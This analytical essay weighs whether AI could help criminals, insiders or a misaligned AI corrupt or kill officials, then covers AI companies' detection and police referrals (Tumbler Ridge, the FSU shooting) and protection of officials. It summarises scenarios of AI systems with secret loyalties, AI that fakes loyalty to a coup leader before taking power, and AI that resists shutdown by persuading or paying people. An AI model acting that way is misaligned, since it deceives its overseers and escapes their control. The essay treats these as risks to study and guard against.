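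Both organisations had thousands of armed men and years of practice. Each won a concession on the policy that bothered it most, and the Medellín cartel's was by far the larger, but neither came close to running its country. Obscure local murders may intimidate while famous ones provoke a backlash, but the evidence for the backlash comes almost entirely from one summer in Italy.

### Holding many officials at once

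Controlling a government would require power over many officials at once, for as long as the principal wanted to govern. The main argument that AI makes this feasible is that copies of an AI system could deal with far more officials than human handlers can, and wouldn't get bored, quit or testify. A principal who failed with one official could wait for the next.

Replacing human handlers with AI removes the handlers who might talk, but not the officials. Suppose the principal needs 51 votes in a legislature and, as assumed earlier, each blackmailed official has a 3% chance a month of telling someone. With ten human handlers, each as likely to talk as an official, the chance that everybody keeps quiet for a month is 0.97⁶¹, or about 16%. Replacing all ten with AI raises it only to 0.97⁵¹, or about 21%. Bribed officials have more reason to keep quiet, but even if the monthly risk were a tenth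 as large, the chance that all 51 keep quiet for a year would be only about 16%.

The officials also leave office. If they serve four more years on average, the principal loses about one a month and has to corrupt a replacement to keep the same number. Killing opponents would not solve this problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, as attempts on national leaders have, and one successor in five favours the principal. Gaining a single office would then take 20 attempts on average, while the surviving officials got more and more protection.

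How much damage one discovery does depends on where it leads. Let R be the average number of further corrupt officials whom investigators find through each one they catch. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

which is 2 officials if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. At 1 or above, a single arrest can unravel the whole scheme. In February 1992 police in Milan arrested Mario Chiesa, who ran an old people's home, for taking a modest bribe. His confession led to others, and within two years the Christian Democrats, who had dominated Italian governments since the 1940s, had dissolved their party. A single leaked video did much the same to Montesinos's network in Peru.

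AI could raise or lower R. If each copy of an AI system deals with different officials, no copy can betray the officials the others deal with, whereas a human fixer who knows everybody can. But if all the copies run on one company's servers, a single investigation may find them all.

All this assumes that the principal wants lasting control. Controlling a few officials for a few weeks could do far more harm if they made a decision that was hard to reverse, such as suspending an election or giving one person command of a new kind of force. Whether separate crimes could add up to a catastrophe depends largely on whether a few officials can make such decisions.

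### Seizing power without winning people over

The most developed account of such a seizure of power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers to obey them, civil servants to carry out their decisions, and enough of the population to keep working. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had one, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

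Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence in three ways.

- A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. In one of its fictional examples, a military in a hurry to keep up with a rival buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which comes first, so in some situations they will obey an illegal order.
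- AI systems could have secret loyalties, meaning that they appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. The likeliest culprit is the head of an AI company. He could order the systems that do the company's research to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until some descendant was running military equipment.
- A few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They could use them to take over military robots, or to design and build their own.

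If this is right, assassination, blackmail and bribery are a worse way for an insider to take power. A president who wants the army to surround parliament today has to win over officers, and each one approached may become a witness. With an army of obedient machines, the president would not need to bribe anyone. In Forethought's scenarios, violence against officials comes late. One fictional chief executive sends small drones to "neutralise" key officials only after his company has replaced its workforce and built a vast industrial base.

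Forethought's account depends on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields and robots that can fully replace soldiers, and Forethought acknowledges that today's systems are far from this. It also thinks it would currently be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Researchers have trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

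The gap in knowledge that exclusive access would create is already partly visible. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That reason is respectable, and Anthropic had invited the scrutiny, but the public, and presumably most legislators, must take the conclusions largely on trust.

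Forethought may also understate how much officials would matter. Someone has to approve the purchase of the robots, decide whose orders they follow and certify that they are safe. In its story about a president who fills the government with loyal AI, officials resign in protest and judges let the plan go ahead. An insider who lacked a signature or a judge's vote could try to get it by bribery or blackmail, and would need the official to cooperate only once.

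Insiders can also benefit from attacks they had nothing to do with. After a gunman killed Sergei Kirov, the Communist Party leader in Leningrad, in December 1934, Stalin used the murder to justify summary trials and then mass purges. Historians still argue about whether Stalin was involved. The study of assassination attempts provides weak support for the same point. After failed attempts on autocrats, later changes of leader were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to follow the rules than after comparable years without an attempt.

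### How long a task an AI system can sustain

Whether AI could run a long campaign depends partly on how well it handles long tasks. METR measures this by giving models tasks, mostly in software, and recording how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long those people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 61 hours. At 80% success, the horizon falls to about 70 minutes. Stronger models have come out since, but METR's tasks were already becoming too easy to measure them, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

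METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the 6.4 doublings needed to go from 12 hours to 1,000, or about six months of full-time work, would be complete around the middle of 2028.

There is good reason not to rely on this extrapolation, because equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steeply. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

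METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

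Companies' records of real work also show AI agents achieving less than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, up from 13% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He has a point about the level of ability, but the increase since March suggests that agents are improving at real work.

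Controlling an official for two years would mostly involve waiting, so in METR's sense it is closer to a long series of short tasks than to a single two-year task. An agent might handle each of those short tasks well. But errors would be harder to recover from than in programming, where a failed program can be run again, because a frightened official may already have called the police. An agent with a 99% chance of handling each exchange correctly would have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 exchanges without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰). The exchanges would also require judgement about people, which is closer to what the models did badly in November than to what they did well.

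Current AI systems could plausibly do much of the research and correspondence for a campaign that people supervised. The evidence doesn't support the claim that they could run a whole campaign unsupervised for months against people trying to stop it. A forecast for 2028 would be much less certain.

### The dispute over how soon and how large

Some well-informed people think this is far too relaxed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance of either a disaster with very many deaths or the overthrow of the government within six months. The magazine calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier. Most researchers who worry about such risks expect the danger to be a few years away.

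Much of the alarm came from METR's findings at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. AI seemed to account for most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting human researchers.

The key question is whether better AI would speed up research enough to produce still better AI at an ever faster rate. If so, the superhuman systems Forethought describes could arrive suddenly, with one company far ahead. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, says in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments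 could still slow progress.

The most alarmed researchers worry mostly about AI systems that could overpower humanity, not about officials taking bribes. Ajeya Cotra of METR described a feedback loop that could produce systems able to quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Such systems would have little need to compromise officials. Crimes against officials would matter most before then, when AI could make them easier but whoever directed it still needed people's cooperation. The dispute is partly about how long that period will last, and on the fastest forecasts it would be short.

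### What each principal would gain and lack

| Principal | What AI adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A person or criminal group | Cheap research and many approaches at once | Believable threats and promises; any means of governing |
| A state or an insider | Staff who neither refuse nor testify | For now, AI that can replace soldiers and civil servants |
| A misaligned AI system | Many copies working towards one goal | A body, money, legal standing and human supporters |

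Criminals would probably gain the most in the near term, because a gang that wants a planning permit or a lighter sentence needs only one or two officials, and AI could help it try in many more towns. Enough of this would seriously damage local government without giving anyone control of the state. A foreign intelligence service already has money and experienced recruiters, so AI adds less to each operation, but it too would have trouble keeping control of dozens of officials for years.

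An insider such as a head of government already has most of what the other two lack, including command of the army and the power to dismiss officials instead of blackmailing them. Insiders are therefore the most dangerous of the three if Forethought's assumptions come true, and their decisive steps might look like ordinary appointments and purchases. Until those assumptions hold, insiders still need other people to cooperate, as would-be autocrats always have.

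A misaligned AI system acting alone is in the weakest position. It would have to persuade or pay people who could shut it down, and the evidence that current models would even try comes mainly from contrived tests. It could do better by working for someone. Forethought considers a coup leader whose AI systems only pretend to be loyal. The coup might well succeed, and the systems could then take power from the leader who had put them in control of the army.

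## What AI developers can refuse, detect and report

Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot to plan a killing, or a commercial AI agent to run a blackmail scheme, does so on a company's computers. The company can train the model to refuse, use other software to screen conversations, have employees read the worrying ones, close the account and call the police.

### What a model can see when it refuses

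Developers train models to refuse by rewarding them for declining harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The model has to decide from the text it receives. That text seldom identifies the user, and the model can't observe what the user does offline. GAO's short briefing *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) concludes that generative AI can't easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. It also cites a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that nobody can fully secure an AI system.

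A single message often gives a model little evidence of what the user intends. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University (FSU). WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) quotes chat transcripts from the court records of Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting. Upset about a failed attempt to date a girl, he asked ChatGPT what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug", and it gave a consoling reply. He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. Many lonely people might ask the first question, and a journalism student might ask the second.

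Suppose one user in a million is planning violence, and such a user is ten times as likely as anyone else to ask each of four questions. One question raises the chance that the user is planning violence to about 1 in 100,000. All four raise it by a factor of 10,000, to about 1 in 100, if they are independent clues. They seldom are, because a hunter who asks about one gun will probably ask about another. Even at 1 in 100, about 99 in 100 users who ask all four questions are not planning violence.

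A long conversation gives a model more information about the user, but models don't always use it. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested ten chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. They graded about 1,800 responses to antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant prompts on a five-point scale of risk. The average for mainstream models rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, and the models didn't become much more careful as the user moved closer to action. Both averages are low, and only one mainstream response in 30 was high-risk. But a model tended to keep the style it had adopted, so the high-risk responses probably cluster in the same conversations.

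### Screening by a second system

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads messages and labels them. It can check the chatbot's answer as well as the user's question, and a user who has persuaded the chatbot to answer still has to get past the classifier. In early 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, with only a slight increase in refusals of harmless requests.

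That test covered chemical weapons and similar subjects, which very few people need detailed answers about. But constituents, journalists and hunters ask about politicians' public appearances or ordinary firearms every day, so a classifier that blocked such questions would mostly block innocent people.

A company can also run a classifier over an account's history. *OpenAI faces criminal investigation after murder suspect asked ChatGPT* (Thubron, 2026) describes the case of a man charged with murdering two University of South Florida students. Prosecutors allege that he asked ChatGPT about putting a person in a dumpster and, two days later, whether someone could change a car's identification number. The second question reveals little unless it is read together with the first. To find such links, though, the company has to store and search everyone else's private conversations too.

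A warning is also useless unless it leads to action. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources over 100 times.

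### A million false alarms

A very accurate detector will still mostly flag the wrong people if what it looks for is rare enough. Take an imaginary service with a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 900 true alerts and about a million false ones, so the chance that a flagged user is planning violence is

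900 / (900 + 999,999) ≈ 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. An error rate of 0.1% sounds tiny, but the service has about a million harmless users for every dangerous one.

No police force could do much with such a list, so the company needs further stages. Suppose that its staff read every flagged conversation, recognise 80% of the planners and wrongly pass on 1% of the others. The company then reports users to the police only if they meet a strict rule, such as having stated a target and date. Among the users passed on by staff, 70% of the planners and 1% of the others meet this rule, compared with 85% and 5% for a looser rule.

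| Stage | People planning violence | Everyone else | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| After staff review | 720 | about 10,000 | 7% |
| Reported under the strict rule | 504 | about 100 | 83% |
| Reported under the looser rule | 612 | about 500 | 55% |

Under the strict rule, most reports are correct, but the company fails to report 496 of the 1,000 planners, including 216 whom its staff had recognised. Under the looser rule, it reports 108 more planners but also sends the police to 400 more innocent people.

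Which rule is better depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. Let H be the average harm that a report prevents if the user really is planning violence, D the harm done by reporting an innocent user, and p the chance that the user is planning violence. Reporting does more good than harm if

p > D / (D + H)

If H is 19 times D, the threshold is 5%, and the company should report everyone still flagged after its staff's review, including about 10,000 innocent people. If H is four times D, the threshold is 20%, and the company needs a further rule. D is not trivial, because a police visit can frighten or endanger an innocent person, and users who fear one may stop confiding in a chatbot that would have calmed them down. H is smaller than the harm of an attack, because the police can't prevent every attack they hear about.

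Dukić and colleagues recommend milder responses, such as de-escalation and referral to support, for users who pose no imminent threat. These would lower D, so a company could use them at a much lower p. They would presumably also prevent fewer attacks.

In this example, staff read the conversations of a million harmless people, who lose privacy before anyone is reported. At ten minutes per person, the review would take about 80 full-time staff a year, which a large company can afford. If the detector wrongly flagged another million people every week, the company would need more than 4,000 reviewers.

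Real reviewers might do worse than the 1% error rate assumed here, because the harmless users a detector flags are those who most resemble attackers, such as novelists writing a murder or people fantasising in anger. Threats to politicians may be especially hard to pick out because politicians attract a lot of angry but lawful talk. "Planning violence" is also not a fixed category, since some of the 1,000 would never have acted.

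### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Six of them died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system detected the shooter's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then examined it. According to the letter, the company banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the reviewers did find a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leaders declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. No court has tested that claim. If it is true,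 detection and review worked as intended, and only the final rule on referrals kept the shooter from being reported.

OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that it was cautious about referring users to police because doing so too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. That harm is real, but it is hard to see how it could outweigh even a modest chance of a school shooting.

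The ban achieved little because the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. Banning a user also warns them that the company has noticed their activity, and if they move to another service, the company can no longer see what they do.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa that month. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate if the company did not change (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds of the automated systems.

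OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria some months before the letter. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and the company may refer users even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the Tumbler Ridge account if it discovered the account today. If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, applying them to accounts banned under the old ones might have identified this account for referral in time.

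Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Canada's government doesn't appear to have made reporting compulsory. In September the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

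Geist, a Canadian law professor, would rather have more transparency than more reports to the police. Companies could do both, and transparency would help settle how much reporting is right. If companies published how many users they reported and what the police found, outsiders could estimate how often a report is justified.

### A referral that led to an arrest

In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began telling ChatGPT about his break-up with a girlfriend. He wrote that he would kill her "by the end of this month", according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave the county sheriff two months of his chat history. Deputies arrested him six days later, in May, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted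 To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone, and a judge gave him eight years' probation.

Zhou had described a victim, a place and a method, so even a strict rule would have covered his case. The police also had evidence from outside the chats, because his former girlfriend had kept screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her. Someone planning to attack an official may never have contacted the victim, so there may be no such messages.

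It is impossible to know whether the referral prevented a murder. Zhou told ChatGPT that he owned guns, but his lawyer said he didn't. According to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*, the sheriff's office received Zhou's messages without the chatbot's replies, so it couldn't tell from them whether ChatGPT had encouraged him or tried to dissuade him. The published accounts don't give the date of OpenAI's report. If Zhou set his deadline in March, it had passed weeks before his arrest.

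### What the written rules require

Under OpenAI's published rule, as described in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), its reviewers may notify the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Google's general policy on user data allows it to inform a government agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta's rules for its social networks provide for working with the police if it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm. Google and Meta did not write these rules specifically for chatbots, and all three companies leave themselves considerable discretion.

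The rules are about physical harm, so they fit assassination much better than blackmail or bribery. A user who asks an agent to search a legislator's stolen emails for secrets, or to word a bribe offer to a planning officer, isn't threatening anyone's life. The company might close the account, but these rules don't call for it to report the user to the police.

### Models that nobody monitors

None of these safeguards covers an open-weight model on a private computer. Its user can remove the refusals, and the developer has no account to review or close. A company that hosts a chatbot also might not want safeguards. In the study by Dukić and colleagues, a chatbot from the social network Gab gave high-risk responses to 162 of 180 prompts. Developers also can't see what people hired by AI agents do, so the marketplaces where agents hire them would have to do their own screening.

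A careful attacker who learns that developers of commercial chatbots report users will use other tools. But Zhou described his plans to ChatGPT for weeks, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter kept using it after being banned. By monitoring use, developers are likely to catch impulsive or isolated people more often than criminal gangs or intelligence services.

### Who is liable

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. An initial review of the logs indicated that Ikner had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the campus would be busy, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Uthmeier said that if a person had given the answers, "we would be charging them with murder". His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats. He soon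 extended the investigation to the University of South Florida killings.

Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". OpenAI said it had identified the suspect's account after learning of the shooting and had given the information to the police.

Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out knowledge and intent, the hardest part of the case. Someone who helps a murderer is normally guilty only if they knew or intended what they were helping with. ChatGPT is not a legal person, which is the gap Krook describes, and there is no public evidence that anybody at OpenAI read Ikner's messages before the attack. In September Uthmeier proposed a law creating criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes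 criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Such a law would be less necessary if existing law clearly covered OpenAI.

Florida is also suing OpenAI in a civil case that began on 1 June. The state asked for an injunction in late September, Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. It wants the court to stop the company from developing new models without outside supervision and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*.

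Survivors and victims' families have brought their own suits against OpenAI over the FSU shooting. In October, OpenAI argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The second point matters because people injured by a defective product often don't have to prove that its maker was careless. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). No court appears to have ruled on these arguments by early December.

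The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger argument about knowledge, since OpenAI's staff had read the shooter's messages. British Columbia sued in San Francisco on 21 September for negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting and selling a defective product. There are 37 other American lawsuits over the shooting. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone has a duty to take reasonable care to protect that person. The San Francisco court would have to decide whether a chatbot company has a similar duty towards strangers.

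One telephone call might have prevented the shooting, as British Columbia claims, but a warning to police is not always enough. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. He later killed the woman he had talked about.

If companies are liable only for what their employees have read, they have a reason to read less. A duty based on what a competent company would have noticed removes that incentive. But it also encourages companies to report every doubtful case, which in the illustration above meant reporting 10,000 innocent people.

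### Duties to report, and Congress in 2027

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but merely permits them to report a danger to someone's life. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to notify the police promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens a person's life or safety, though it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury, but generally not a user's request for help with a shooting.

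Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leading proposals include mandatory incident reporting, federal safety standards and independent evaluation, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Such a law would cover an agent that attacks a company, but it would cover a case like Tumbler Ridge only if Congress defined an incident to include a user's threats.

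Other proposals might indirectly affect how companies handle threats. In September 2026 senators discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

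Senate Democrats haven't agreed on how to proceed. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee on AI and strong requirements for outside evaluation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, opposes a new committee but hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. With 56 of 100 seats, Democrats will need four Republicans to end debate on most bills. President Trump has repeatedly said little regulation is needed, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House.

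## Protecting officials and public decisions

An AI company can interrupt an operation only while somebody is using its service. Police, banks, auditors and officials can interrupt it at other points, mostly with methods older than AI. These methods all require money, time or some loss of openness, and AI weakens some of them much more than others.

### Finding attackers before they act

Protective intelligence is the work of finding and assessing people who may attack an official before they act. Much of current practice comes from the US Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) describes the project for local police. It covered all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996, or to have approached one in order to attack. These people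 were responsible for 74 incidents, and 67 of the people acted alone. The researchers collected court, police and medical records on everyone and interviewed 24 of them.

Hardly any of the attacks were impulsive. The attackers usually developed the idea over weeks, months or years, and many considered more than one target. More than half had suffered a serious setback in the previous year, such as losing a job or a partner. About two-thirds had said or written something suggesting that they were considering an attack, often to relatives, friends or colleagues.

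They seldom warned the target. None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had directly threatened the victim beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of all 83 had threatened the target or told a law enforcement agency. Meloy and Amman (2016), in *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015*, found a similar pattern in 56 later attacks, where two of the 39 attackers with available information had made a direct threat.

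One likely reason is that a threat puts the target on guard, so someone planning an attack has good reason not to make one. Many people who make threats want to frighten someone or vent their anger. But the numbers may also be biased, because police investigate threats and may have stopped some people who would otherwise have attacked. Those people would be missing from a list of attackers. Fein and Vossekuil raise this possibility and still advise investigators to follow up threats.

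Profiling potential attackers works no better. In *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*, Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues give the example of Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Gerald Ford in 1975. She was a stocky American accountant in her mid-forties, while the accepted profile at the time was a slightly built, unemployed man between 20 and 40, born abroad. The two studies of attackers also differ on criminal records. Few people in the Secret Service study had been arrested for violent crimes, whereas 28 of the 36 attackers whose history Meloy and Amman could establish had a violent criminal past.

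Investigators therefore focus on what a person is doing. They identify people with an unusual interest in an official, check what those people say against other sources, and try to reduce the risk, whether by arrest, medical care or regular contact.

Neither study had a comparison group of people who never attacked anyone. They show how often attackers had confided in somebody, but not what share of people who say such things go on to attack, which must be very small. Protective intelligence has the same base-rate problem as an AI company's detector, but investigators, unlike the company, can talk to the person's family and look at what he has done offline.

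AI could weaken this method, which interrupts attacks during planning, by changing whom attackers confide in. Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin. If more attackers do the same, warnings that used to reach a brother or a colleague will reach a company, which may not refer them to the police. If an AI system planned an attack for its own ends, there would be no relatives to notice a change in behaviour, so warnings would have to come from the people it tried to hire.

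### What the threat counts measure

The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, investigated 14,938 cases of worrying statements, behaviour or communications in 2025, up 58% from 9,474 in 2024 (U.S. Capitol Police, *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025*, 2026). In 2017 they investigated 3,939 (U.S. Capitol Police, *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2024*, 2025). The Secret Service, which protects the president and other national leaders, had handled 10,000 threat-related cases in 2026 by late July, according to ABC News' *'Off the charts'* (2026).

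British members of Parliament reported almost 1,000 alleged crimes to a specialist police team in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019, according to Newswav's *Safety initiative right but depressing, says sister of murdered MP Jo Cox*. The most common were malicious messages, harassment and damage to buildings. The Institute for Government's *MPs' security* reports that 27% of the 224 MPs who answered a survey in spring 2025 had received death threats. Only about a third of MPs responded, and those who had been threatened may have been more willing to respond.

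These figures don't measure the risk of assassination. The American count includes statements that are merely worrying, and the 2025 announcement describes a somewhat broader category than the 2024 one. The Capitol Police opened a 24-hour reporting centre in 2024 and say their outreach has brought in more reports. Some of the increase is therefore probably due to better reporting, although a near-quadrupling in eight years is hard to explain that way alone.

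AI may make counts of threats even less informative, because software can write a thousand threats as easily as one. Each threat still takes an investigator's time. Police could use AI to sort them, but attackers rarely threaten their targets, so the most important cases are unlikely to be among them.

### Home addresses after the Minnesota shootings

On 14 June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state representative and former speaker, and her husband Mark at their home. He also shot and wounded State Senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette at theirs. Police found notebooks in the suspect's car that listed people-search websites, which sell or give away addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names. Companies that collect and sell such information are called data brokers. Adler, Kadri and Sharma (2025) write that the suspect listed 11 sites and had information on 45 Democratic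 legislators.

Legislators' home addresses became a political issue because they could be found without hacking. It is less certain that data brokers supplied them to the suspect. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported soon after the shootings that it was unclear whether he had used people-search sites or public records. He wrote in his notes that most American property records are public, according to an FBI affidavit quoted by The Record.

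The best-known law on the subject, New Jersey's Daniel's Law, predates the Minnesota case. The state passed it after a gunman killed Daniel Anderl, the son of a federal judge, at the family's home there in 2020. It lets judges, police officers, lawmakers and certain other officials demand that companies stop publishing their home address and phone number. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, lists a federal act named after Anderl that protects judges. According to Newstalk ZB's *Minnesota shooting targeting political figures renews calls for online privacy laws*, data brokers are challenging New Jersey's law as a violation of free speech, and critics object that it doesn't cover private individuals such as stalking victims.

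Other laws give everyone a right to deletion. Minnesota's took effect weeks after the shootings, and Steve Elkins, a state legislator, announced that he would send requests to a long list of brokers to see whether they complied, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The difficulty is that one failure is enough. If 11 sites hold an address and each removes it with a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one still has it is

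1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

or 43%. Real compliance may be lower. When Consumer Reports tested people-search sites in 2024, requests that people sent by hand removed about 70% of the listings. At that rate, the address would almost certainly survive somewhere. California has tried to solve this with a single request that reaches every registered broker, and brokers have had to act on those requests since August 2026.

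Laws that keep officials' home addresses private make it harder for an attacker to find them. AI weakens these laws because it can combine property records, photographs and old news reports itself, without relying on a data broker. The laws may still stop someone impulsive, or someone who wants dozens of addresses at once. They also make it harder to hold legislators accountable, since legislators usually have to live in the district they represent and journalists have used addresses to catch some who didn't. Minnesota Star Tribune's *Proposed ‘safety’ bill would undermine accountability for lawmakers* (2025), an opinion article on a federal bill for members of Congress, argues that the bill would hinder watchdogs without fully stopping brokers. An election office could meet most of this objection by confirming that a legislator lives in the district without publishing the street.

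### Who gets protection

WSFL's *Threats against members of Congress surged in 2025* notes that taxpayers pay for the security of American governors and congressional leaders, but that ordinary members of Congress have less protection. Most state legislators and councillors have even less. In Britain, the head of London's police, Sir Mark Rowley, said that a "small number of tens of individuals" justify personal police protection, according to LBC's *Security of politicians and royals to be urgently reviewed, says Home Secretary*.

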